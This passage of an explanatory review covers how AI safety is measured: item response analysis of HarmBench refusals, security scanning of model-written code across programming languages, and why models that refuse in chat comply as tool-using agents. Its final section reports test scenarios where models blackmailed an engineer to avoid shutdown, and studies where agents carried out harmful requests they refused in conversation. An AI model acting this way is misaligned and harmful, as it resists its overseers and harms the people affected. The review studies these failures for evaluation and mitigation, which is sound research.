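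In the two-parameter model, one response to an item gives a²P(1 − P) of information about θ, where P is the probability of a safe response. This falls from 0.22a² at P = 0.67, the average pass rate on the fourth dataset, HarmBench, to 0.07a² at P = 0.93. Saturation is common in safety testing. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes substantial ceiling effects, but also found that IRT can still separate some models whose raw scores cluster at the top.

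Saturation depends on the models as well as the prompts, so the three datasets might still distinguish between weaker models. The grader can also cause saturation. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models with every combination of prompts and grader from five benchmarks. The ForbiddenQuestions grader marked 97% of responses to that benchmark's own prompts unsafe, which left almost no room for differences between models. The other four graders marked between about 12% and 45% of the same responses unsafe.

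Stewart and colleagues therefore analysed only HarmBench. They dropped two items, leaving 398: 199 standard requests, 99 contextual ones and 100 about copyright. *BenchMIRT* (2026), a study by the American non-profit institute Ai2, gives examples of each type. A standard request might ask for a phishing email, a contextual one might supply someone's email and ask for a reply that gets that person to click on a malware link, and a copyright one might ask for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had graded the responses on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as safe only if both models gave it the top mark.

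### Predicting hidden responses with one trait or three

If one trait explains the responses, an IRT model with one θ per test-taker should predict unseen responses about as well as a model with several. Stewart and colleagues fitted IRT models to a random four-fifths of the responses and compared how well they predicted the rest, repeating this for five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the IRT model gave to the response that occurred. Lower scores are better, and predicting a 67% chance of a safe response every time would score about 0.63.

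| IRT model | Traits | Log-loss | Typical p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Equal discriminations (Rasch) | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Two-parameter with a floor | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| One trait per request type | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| One trait per type of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

Each item has its own "floor", the minimum chance of a safe response from even the least safe model. In the three-trait version, each test-taker has separate levels for standard, contextual and copyright requests, and each item depends only on the level for its own type. This version beat the best one-trait version in all five splits. It also has fewer parameters (1,039 against 1,275), so its advantage doesn't come from extra flexibility. Seven traits did about as well as three, so the evidence against a single trait is stronger than the evidence for exactly three.

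The two-parameter model's score of 0.470 may be unreliable, because the fitting procedure probably failed to find good values. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so a correctly fitted two-parameter model would fit the training responses at least as well. The reported fit statistics imply that it fitted them worse, and the Rasch model also scored much better. Stewart and colleagues were right to use 0.322 as the benchmark for a single trait.

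Copyright accounts for much of the difference. The levels for standard and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while the copyright level correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a song depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, so a model that can't recall the lyrics passes without refusing. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright items were much less closely tied to safety than the other two types.

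When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and repeated the comparison, separate levels for standard and contextual requests still predicted better than one level in all five splits. But using separate levels lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome from 74.6% to 75.7%. They conclude that some structure remains but do not claim to have shown two distinct traits. Some of that structure could also come from similarities between related models. For example, the 81 entries include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended thinking.

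### Thirteen flagged items, then one

In the second test, Stewart and colleagues looked for items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models differed despite having the same level of refusal. Only these two developers had at least eight models in the data, with 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. Their average pass rates were close, at 86.6% for OpenAI and 88.9% for Anthropic.

The researchers sorted the models into three bands by estimated level and applied the Mantel-Haenszel method to each item. To set a cutoff, they simulated 5,000 response tables without DIF and recorded the largest statistic in each. They flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima, so the chance of any false flag across all the items should be about 5%.

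This procedure flagged 13 of the 398 items when the researchers matched models on a single level across all items. It flagged one item, a contextual request, when they matched models separately within each request type. A logistic regression check flagged 17 items with the single level and two with matching within request types.

Mixing traits can produce such flags. Suppose, for example, that an evaluation has 300 harmful requests and 100 copyright requests, and that all models from developer A share one profile while all models from developer B share another.

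| Developer | Harmful requests passed | Copyright requests passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270 of 300 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 330 |
| B | 240 of 300 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 330 |

Matching on the total treats all these models as equally safe. On a typical copyright item, the odds of passing are 9 for B and 1.5 for A, a ratio of 6. On a typical harmful request, they are 9 for A and 4 for B, a ratio of 2.25. On the delta scale, these ratios have magnitudes of 4.2 and 1.9, both above 1.5, where the ETS category for the most DIF begins. With enough models, nearly every item would be flagged, even though none is faulty. Zieky's geometry questions on an algebra test show DIF for the same reason.

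If the analyst instead matches models on their copyright score before comparing them on a copyright item, the flags disappear, but developer A's models still pass far fewer copyright requests. This gap now counts as impact, a real difference in the copyright level, so an analyst who looks only at the list of flagged items will miss it.

Stewart and colleagues give a similar warning about their own result. They estimate the level for each request type from the same items that they then test for DIF, so matching on that level can hide a real difference between developers in that area. If one company trained its models especially hard against hacking requests, matching on the hacking score would remove most of the evidence. If every item had its own level, no item could show DIF. The fall from 13 flags to one is therefore to be expected if the developers' models have different strengths and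 the single score mixes them. Seeing those strengths would require each developer's average level by request type, but the study gives the two developers' averages only for HarmBench as a whole.

The fall also looks less complete under a weaker cutoff. When the researchers judged each item against its own simulated results, 94 of the 398 items exceeded the 95% mark under the single level, compared with about 20 expected by chance. After matching within request type, 50 still did. Each of these 50 is weak evidence on its own, but together they suggest that request type doesn't explain all the differences between the two developers.

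Matching by HarmBench's seven types of harm left two flagged items, both about cybercrime. Logistic regression flagged four cybercrime items and one on misinformation.

Stewart and colleagues say the number of flags under the single score may be inflated because one developer's models are not independent cases. Poor matching could have added more flags if they matched models on the one-trait version, which fits badly. Both graders are also among the 81 models, and one is from OpenAI. A grader that favours its own developer's style on some items would produce DIF between developers.

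### A large gap without flagged items

Stewart and colleagues also compared 48 closed models, which users can access only through a company's service, with 33 models whose weights are openly available or nearly so. The closed models passed 77.6% of the items on average and the open ones 50.7%. This gap of 27 percentage points is more than ten times the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, but no item was flagged under the single level or after finer matching.

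This is impact without DIF, as in the phishing example in the first section. Open and closed models at the same level fail roughly the same items, which supports using one scale for both groups. The result has two limits. First, each group contains many developers, and their opposite peculiarities can cancel out. An item that is unusually hard for OpenAI's models and unusually easy for Anthropic's may look normal for closed models as a whole. Second, DIF analysis would miss graders that were slightly harsher on the writing style of all open models, just as it would miss a grader that was stricter with all C code. Part of the 27 points could come from such a bias.

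### Is safety one trait?

Stewart and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Zhang and colleagues, who used factor analysis and concluded that safety is mainly one trait. Factor analysis uses the correlations between items to find the main directions in which models differ, and each direction's eigenvalue measures how much variation lies along it. On MultiJail, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. On XSafety, it was 3.31 times the second, just above the cutoff of 3 that Zhang and colleagues had adopted, and they called this result borderline. They think models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism.

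A high ratio shows that one direction dominates, but it doesn't rule out others. Suppose half the items measure one trait, half measure another, and the two traits correlate at r. Without noise, the ratio of the eigenvalues is (1 + r)/(1 − r), which exceeds 3 when r exceeds 0.5 and reaches 7.37 when r is about 0.76. Stewart and colleagues' levels for standard and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, which would give a ratio of 8.3. The two studies can therefore both be right, because all refusals can share a strong common tendency while a second, related one still improves predictions.

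Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, disagree more sharply with the idea of a single trait. They tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, which also covered truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests (over-refusal). They used the two-parameter model to estimate each AI model's level on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the levels of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor fitted badly and explained 47% of the variance, while two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They later used the benchmark results to audit individual models.

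| Factor | Benchmarks | How responses are graded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | text similarity; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | matching of set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores to models that answer harmless requests that look harmful. Models' levels on it correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with their levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Refusal strictness correlated with contextual harm at 0.65 but was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01).

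Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot clearly tell from their data whether there are two factors or three. Some statistical criteria favoured two and others three, and only the finding that there is more than one factor held up throughout. The right-hand column of the table suggests a further doubt, because the factors correspond to the grading methods. AdvBench is a collection of plainly harmful requests, so one would expect it to group with HarmBench, but it groups with the only other benchmark whose grader searches for set phrases.

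Other studies suggest that grading methods can have this effect. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In a subset of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared response and grading format was a better predictor than a shared topic of how closely two benchmarks' model rankings agreed. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, changing the grader moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099). They call this result suggestive because they had only 13 models. Part of what looks like a third safety trait may therefore be a difference between graders.

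### How the choice of items and models shapes the answer

MultiJail was designed as a set of harmful requests. It has no copyright category, and it doesn't test over-refusal, because refusing even its benign-looking prompts counts as safe. It therefore lacks the kinds of items that separated most clearly from the rest in the other two studies. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also seem to have left out HarmBench's copyright items, since their version has 296 items, 196 of them standard requests. They found their factors by comparing whole benchmarks, whereas Stewart and colleagues looked for differences within one.

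Adding unrelated tests to an analysis can make safety look more unified. Ai2 analysed ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks together, for 100 open models, and found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. Differences among types of refusal are small compared with the difference between refusing harmful requests and solving mathematics problems. Ai2 notes that a different choice of benchmarks could reveal other dimensions.

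The number of runs per prompt also affects how much variance the main direction captures. When Zhang and colleagues simulated responses that depended on a single trait, it captured 24% with one run per prompt and 73% with ten, because random variation between runs averages out. They ran MultiJail ten times but XSafety once, so noise may explain some of the drop from 7.37 to 3.31.

The choice of models also affects the result. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the Grok configurations without a reasoning step had an average θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 overall. When a few related models fail many more items than the others, those items all correlate with one another, and a single dominant factor can appear even if the remaining models differ in several ways. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a study of agent benchmarks, removing Meta's models changed one safety benchmark's weight on the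 main component from 0.33 to −0.10, and the researchers decided not to infer a general safety factor.

### What to match on

If Zhang and colleagues are right that one trait dominates, analysts can match models on a level estimated from all the items, which is more precise than one estimated from a few. Their comparison of languages depends less on this assumption than a comparison of developers does, because they tested the same configurations, with the same profiles of strengths and weaknesses, in every language. They also checked whether τ, the prompt-specific gap between languages, reflected a second trait, and found that language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of its variation.

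Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results are a reason not to match models on an average of all safety benchmarks. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 40% of harmless ones, while another refuses 60% and answers 75%. Both average 67.5%, but matching them would make almost every harmful request look biased against the second model. In their data, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had an average correlation of −0.18 as scored and 0.78 after the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores. Reversing them makes the average a consistent measure of strictness, which is useful for matching, but a high value no longer means that a model is safer in every respect, because a model that refuses everything would score highest.

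Desai and colleagues treat refusal and over-refusal as separate traits. For pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark, giving each model two trait levels instead of one raised the AUC by 0.062, compared with 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks. Some of this larger gain may come from the method, since their one-trait statistical model could not represent two benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions. Separate levels would still be needed to recognise a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

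Stewart and colleagues' results favour matching on several levels at once when comparing developers. Using logistic regression, an analyst can control for each model's levels on standard, contextual and copyright requests and test whether the developer still makes a difference. With 32 related models, though, the estimate would be very uncertain. A more modest approach is to run the test with both coarse and fine matching, and publish each developer's average level by request type alongside the flags. If a flag disappears under fine matching, readers can turn to those averages. If it remains, as on the two cybercrime items, they have reason to read the prompt and the responses.

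## Secure code in different programming languages

Evaluators often grade model-written code with a scanner, a program that searches source code for signs of security weaknesses without running it. A scanner takes few resources to run and gives the same result each time it checks the same code. But it needs separate rules for each programming language, so a difference in results between two languages may come partly from the rules rather than the code.

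In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) used CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, to compare the security of AI-generated code in four languages. They started with ten unfinished snippets of Python web applications, each easy to complete in a way that introduces one common weakness, such as a password written into the code. They rebuilt the snippets by hand in JavaScript, Java and Go, then had five models complete each snippet ten times in each of the four languages, for a total of 2,000 samples. The table shows the share of samples with at least one weakness.

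| Model | Python | JavaScript | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 90% | 87% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 83% | 76% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 52% | 89% | 73% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 65% | 84% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Average | 68% | 87% | 76% | 49% |

All five models did worst in JavaScript and best in Go. This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the models were tested on the same snippets with the same scanner. One awkward JavaScript snippet or one strict scanner rule would raise all five figures. Each figure also comes from only ten attempts at each of ten tasks, so four or five tasks could account for GPT-4.1's whole 42-point gap between JavaScript and Go.

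The researchers suggest that Go did well because there is less public Go code, so models saw fewer insecure examples in training. For human languages, many researchers had concluded the opposite, that models are least safe where training data are scarce. The researchers did not test their explanation for Go.

Kharma, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code*, compared Python, Java, C++ and C. They wrote 200 tasks whose descriptions favour no language and gave each to five models from 2024, producing 4,000 programs. They scanned the programs with CodeQL and SonarQube and reviewed the key findings by hand. The Python and Java programs compiled and worked more often than the C and C++ programs, and had fewer security findings. Java's good result here doesn't conflict with its poor result in the other comparison, which was against Go rather than C and C++.

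*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, a poster by Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), covers nine languages, the most of the three studies. Eight models each received 150 risky requests per language, plus a second version of each request that added security guidance, and answered every request five times. Experts made the final decision on each response, with help from scanners and GPT-5, and found vulnerable code in more than 56% of every model's responses to the risky requests. There were 6,000 responses to the risky requests per language, but the poster breaks the results down only by model and by type of request. A breakdown by language would be hard to interpret anyway, because the nine include HTML and SQL, and few tasks suit both SQL and C++.

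### Different rules for different languages

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues print some of the flawed code, which shows how much the results depend on the scanner's rules. GPT-4.1 wrote a JavaScript login page that doesn't limit how often a visitor can try to log in, and the study counts this as a weakness. The same model's Python registration page and o4-mini's Java page have no such limit in the printed code either, but the study doesn't count this as a weakness. Missing limits make up 18.6% of the weaknesses in JavaScript but aren't among the common weaknesses the study lists for the other three languages.

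User input passed on without being checked is the largest category in both JavaScript (44.3%) and Java (42.7%). In the two printed examples, the flagged line passes the input to the database as a separate parameter, which is the standard protection against SQL injection (input that the database runs as a command). The Python page handles the user's name the same way but has no such flag. If the missing check is a real fault, all three programs have it.

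These two categories were also among the hardest to fix. When the researchers had each model write its own security instructions and then follow them, the number of flawed samples fell by 75% in Python and 62% in Go, but by only 30% in JavaScript and 19% in Java. Models may be worse at securing JavaScript and Java. Alternatively, much of the flagged code may already have been as safe as the Python code, so asking for safer code would not remove the flags.

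In Go, by contrast, CodeQL missed some weaknesses, so the researchers wrote their own script to search for unsafe file paths, weak hashing and unsafe loading of stored data. Unsafe file paths are the most common weakness in the Go results, at 33.2%, and Go might have looked even safer without the script.

CodeQL's coverage of Python is also incomplete. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) looked for twelve types of weakness in Python code from seven AI tools. CodeQL found no instance of six of the types, and it had no query for three of those six. The study used GPT-4o to look for these six types instead. One of them was the upload of dangerous file types. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues had a snippet that invites this weakness, but they never detected it in the models' original code in any language.

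The first author checked the results by inspecting every sample for false alarms and missed weaknesses, but the printed examples suggest that this inspection didn't apply the same standard to all four languages. A second scanner, Semgrep, gave an average overlap of 0.67, meaning both scanners found about two-thirds of the weaknesses that either of them found. Two outside reviewers examined 96 samples and had agreement scores of 0.94 and 0.78 with the first author. These figures pool all the languages, and the reviewers examined only about 24 samples in each, so the figures can't show whether the grading was equally accurate in JavaScript and Go.

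### How unequal errors change a score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a grader's errors. They apply it to the rate at which graders judge a model's answers harmful, but it holds for any yes-or-no grading:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

A scanner's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of vulnerable programs it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of secure programs it flags.

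Suppose that 30% of a model's programs are vulnerable in each of two languages. In the first language, the scanner flags 90% of the vulnerable programs and 10% of the secure ones, so it flags 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of all programs. In the second, it flags 50% of the vulnerable programs and 5% of the secure ones, so it flags 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 18.5%. The model looks almost twice as insecure in the first language only because the scanner's error rates differ.

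This can happen even when a grader is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected scores are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The grader errs equally often on both, but its errors are mostly misses on the first and mostly false alarms on the second. They therefore recommend reporting a grader's performance separately for each system compared, which for code means for each language.

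An analyst who knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the second language above, this gives 0.135/0.45 = 30%, as it should. The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. Suppose experts check 100 random programs and find 30 vulnerable ones, 15 of which the scanner had flagged. The estimated TPR is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.09. If the real TPR were 0.6, the corrected rate would be 25%, and if it were 0.4, 39%. One hundred programs per language is therefore too few to detect a modest gap between languages.

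The formula also gives the size of the errors needed to explain the gap between JavaScript (87%) and Go (49%). If the JavaScript figure is right and there were no false alarms in Go, the scanner, the script and the hand check together would have to miss 44% of the flawed Go samples for the two languages to be equally insecure. If the Go figure is right, the grading would have to flag about 75% of the secure JavaScript samples by mistake. If there were errors in both languages, each could be smaller. A 75% false alarm rate would be highly unusual for most rules, but a rule that flags every page without a limit on requests could come close if models rarely add such a limit and nobody applies the same rule to Go.

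The share of flawed samples was 33 points higher in Python than in Go for GPT-4.1, but only 9 points higher for o4-mini. Stricter rules for Python don't easily explain this difference, because both models completed the same snippets under the same rules. This suggests that the effect of a programming language depends on the model, as Zhang and colleagues found for human languages, although the evidence comes from only ten tasks.

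### Weaknesses that only some languages have

Some weaknesses are possible only in certain languages. In C and C++, for example, a mistake in managing memory can let a program write data outside the space reserved for it. Python and Java manage memory automatically and prevent most such mistakes.

Whether to count memory errors depends on what the comparison is for. A company deciding whether to let a model write C needs to know the total risk, including memory errors. A researcher testing whether a model applies secure coding practices equally in C and another language should compare only weaknesses that can occur in both, such as hard-coded passwords. Publishing separate figures for all weaknesses and for shared weaknesses serves both readers.

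Kharma and colleagues' results suggest that memory errors do not fully explain the higher numbers in C and C++. They also found more hard-coded secrets and more misuse of cryptography in those languages, and both faults are possible in Python and Java. However, the tasks may be harder in C and C++ because their standard libraries have no cryptographic functions. A model has to choose an outside library or write its own code, which leaves more room for error.

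Differences between frameworks, the ready-made software for building web applications, add to the problem. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues used one web framework or library per language: Flask for Python, Express for JavaScript, servlets for Java and the built-in web library for Go. This means their design can't separate the effect of JavaScript, for example, from the effect of Express.

Scores also depend heavily on the tasks. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) scanned 65,663 Python programs from 73 models and found few security problems, whereas more than half of every model's Python samples were flawed in the ten-snippet study. Snippets chosen to elicit weaknesses produce more of them. If the JavaScript versions of such snippets elicit slightly more weaknesses than the Go versions, the resulting gap would not reflect the models' general habits in either language.

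### Code that does not work

A model can look safer in a language it writes badly if evaluators count broken programs as secure. A program that crashes on startup can't be exploited, and an unfinished one has less code for a scanner to flag. Such failures are common enough to matter. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 programs with compilation or runtime errors, written by seven models in four compiled languages.

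In an invented example, a model writes 100 programs in Python and 100 in C. Of the Python programs, 90 work, and testers can break into 36 of those. Of the C programs, 50 work, and testers can break into 25 of those.

| Score | Python | C |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable, out of all programs | 36% | 25% |
| Exploitable, out of working programs | 40% | 50% |
| Working and not exploitable, out of all programs | 54% | 25% |

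C looks safer on the first score, and the second reverses the order. The third is useful to someone who wants a usable program, but it doesn't separate the model's skill from its attention to security.

Broken code doesn't seem to explain Go's good results in the ten-snippet study. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues had another model write functional tests for the samples. On average, the Go code passed 86% of its tests and the JavaScript code 95%, so some of Go's advantage could come from programs that did not work. But GPT-4.1's code passed 99% of the tests in Go and 100% in JavaScript, and 48% of its Go samples were still flawed, compared with 90% of its JavaScript samples.

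Scoring only the working programs can bias a comparison between languages, because the programs that work in C may be solutions to the easier tasks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) has the same problem when it compares ways of giving a model security requirements. The number of working programs ranged from 18 to 27 out of 28 across nine combinations of method and set-up, so the paper treats the share of working programs that were secure as merely descriptive. An analyst comparing two languages can reduce the problem by using only the tasks for which the model produced working code in both, but the result then may not hold for harder tasks.

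Scanners also tend to flag more in longer programs, and a C program is usually longer than a Python program for the same task. *Beyond Functional Correctness* repeats its analysis with correct programs only and with findings adjusted for length, and several of the differences between models remain. The paper covers only Python, but both adjustments would be at least as useful in a comparison of languages.

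### Running exploits instead of scanning

Newer benchmarks rely much less on scanners because they run the program. Functional tests check that it works, and exploit tests then try to make it do something it should not, such as reveal another user's data. For *BaxBench*, Vero and colleagues (2025) wrote 28 specifications for the server side of web applications and asked models to implement each one in 14 frameworks across six languages. They used the same functional tests and exploits on every version of a program. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs that models from early 2025 produced. Because there are more frameworks than languages, an analyst can also check whether a difference in security comes from a language or from one framework. Vero and colleagues note that scanners' detection rates vary by language, which is a reason to prefer exploits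 when comparing languages.

A successful exploit demonstrates a real weakness, so the FPR is close to zero and the observed rate is roughly TPR × true rate. If the exploits find the same share of vulnerable programs in every language, the observed rates give the correct ratio between two languages even if that share is unknown. For example, if the true rates are 30% and 20% and the TPR is 0.6, the observed rates are 18% and 12%. Both are too low, but their ratio is still 1.5.

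The TPR may still differ between languages, because someone who writes exploits with typical Python mistakes in mind may miss the mistakes that models make in Go. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that a failed search for an exploit is weak evidence that none exists, because testers can explore only a small part of what a large program might do. Experts should therefore examine a sample of the programs that passed the exploit tests in each language, and estimate how many vulnerable ones the tests missed.

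Another limit is the number of specifications. Implementing 28 specifications in 14 frameworks gives 392 programs per model, but only 28 different tasks. If a model's programs were exploitable only in one language on five tasks, and only in the other language on one task, an exact test comparing the two languages would give p = 0.22. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) addresses this by having a language model write new specifications, along with functional tests and exploits for them. In its worked example, the model repairs four trial solutions until they all pass the tests, then reviews the tests and solutions together. This makes new tasks easier to create, but the tests and solutions may share a misunderstanding of the specification.

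*DualGauge* (2025) likewise derives functional and security tests from a single specification. Each test consists of an input and the expected behaviour, so it does not depend on the program's language. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers several languages with both kinds of test, but its 3 projects, 15 smaller requirements and 20 files are too few to compare languages with any precision.

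More realistic benchmarks are not necessarily better for comparing languages. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) describes several that start from existing software projects, including SecureAgentBench and SUSVIBES, which turn past security fixes into tasks for coding agents. These tasks resemble real work more closely than a short specification does, but each comes from a particular project, usually written mainly in one language. A difference between the Java and Python tasks may therefore reflect the projects rather than the languages.

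A fair comparison would combine the best parts of these designs:

- The same models implement each specification several times in every language, and in more than one framework per language where possible.
- Every version faces the same functional and exploit tests, which can then serve as anchor items.
- The main score is the share of working programs that are exploitable, on specifications for which the model produced working code in each of the languages compared.
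- Weaknesses that only some languages allow have a separate score.
- Experts check a random sample in each language, large enough to estimate the tests' errors there.

Until someone publishes results of this kind, the order of JavaScript, Java, Python and Go in the first table is best read as a joint result of the models, the snippets and the scanner. The evidence against C and C++ is somewhat stronger because it comes from 200 shared tasks and includes faults that any language allows, but it also depends on scanners.

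None of these studies tested whether the programming language affects how often models refuse to write malicious programs, or how often they game tests by writing code that passes without doing the task. Refusals would be easier to compare across languages than security in one respect, because a model usually refuses in ordinary prose whatever the programming language. Broken code would still be a problem, because the evaluator would have to decide whether a malicious program that doesn't run counts as a safe response.

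## Safe in conversation, unsafe in agent tasks

A language model becomes an agent when developers let it act through tools, such as an email account or a database. Many models refuse harmful requests in conversation but carry out similar requests as agents. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers, including its own, in fictional scenarios where an agent could reach its goal or avoid shutdown by doing something harmful. Some models acted harmfully, for example by blackmailing an engineer.

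### A gap in Claude 4's safety training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. The researchers concluded that a gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough when people used models mainly for chat.

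Part of the evidence is that harmful behaviour became less common as test models went through more reinforcement learning. But those runs used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about the side effects of training for other skills.

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, so the name used in an item can change its difficulty.

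The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. The table shows how often it took the harmful action, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with harmless responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also discuss ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
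| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every response in the second row's data avoided the harmful action, yet the rate fell by only 7 percentage points. Responses that also explained the choice lowered it much more. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of similar scenarios while using about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user faced the dilemma in its examples and the model only gave advice. The quality of the explanations also mattered. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

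Training on similar scenarios did not improve results in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the similar scenarios. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

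In IRT terms, training on similar scenarios made a few items easier for one version without raising its general safety level θ by much. This is DIF between versions, and an evaluator can detect it only with items that differ from the training data. (Test items that leak into training cause the same problem by accident.)

The advice data succeeded even though it contained only conversations, which complicates the explanation that Claude 4 lacked agent examples. Still, the format of the training examples seems to matter. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety conversations, the model improved slightly faster on the agent scenarios, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. A test in a different format from the safety training may therefore reveal a gap, but will not always do so.

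### Mixed evidence on how far training carries over

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report safety training that did carry over. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with multi-turn conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

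Training on documents about how an AI should behave has had less consistent results. Kutasov and colleagues lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also substantially reduced harmful agent behaviour by training on documents about a model's specification before the usual safety training. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of such training on one model did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests. Documents about aligned and misaligned AIs led to similar scores. The studies used different models, documents and later training, any of which could explain the disagreement.

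Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Until researchers can reliably predict this effect, evaluators have to test each important domain directly.

### The same request in conversation and as a task

The blackmail scenarios have no conversational counterpart, so they do not show how much less safe a model is when it acts as an agent. Several studies from 2026 measure this difference by giving a model the same request in conversation and in an agent task.

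In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents. They left each request unchanged and varied the instructions around it. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in ordinary conversation and 96% when the system prompt described it as an agent but offered no tools. When it had tools but was told to answer in prose, it refused 40% or 55%, depending on the system prompt. When it was told to use the tools, it refused 10%.

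All eight models refused less often when instructed to act than in ordinary conversation, with refusal rates falling by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Refusal rates in conversation did not predict which models' rates would fall most. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both refused 97% of requests in conversation, but as agents they refused 54% and 30%, respectively.

Part of the drop could come from the grading. In the settings without tools, a language model judged the responses, and in the settings with tools, a program searched them for calls to the functions needed for the task. The grader therefore changed at the same step as the first large drop. The program might count a harmless preliminary call as compliance or miss harmful advice written in prose, so it could overstate or understate compliance. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the change of grader and small differences in wording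 may contribute. These factors do not explain the whole effect, because refusal fell again in every model between the two kinds of setting that the program graded.

The models' internal states suggest that they still represented the harm. Rodríguez and colleagues found a pattern in these states that separated harmful from harmless requests in conversation, and the same pattern separated them in the tool setting, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. But with tools, a request had to score as more harmful on this measure before a model would refuse it.

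### Why tools change the response

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop on another set of requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of them in conversation and 3% as an agent. To find the cause, they added the parts of an agent's prompt one at a time and measured how well the model's internal states separated harmful from harmless requests.

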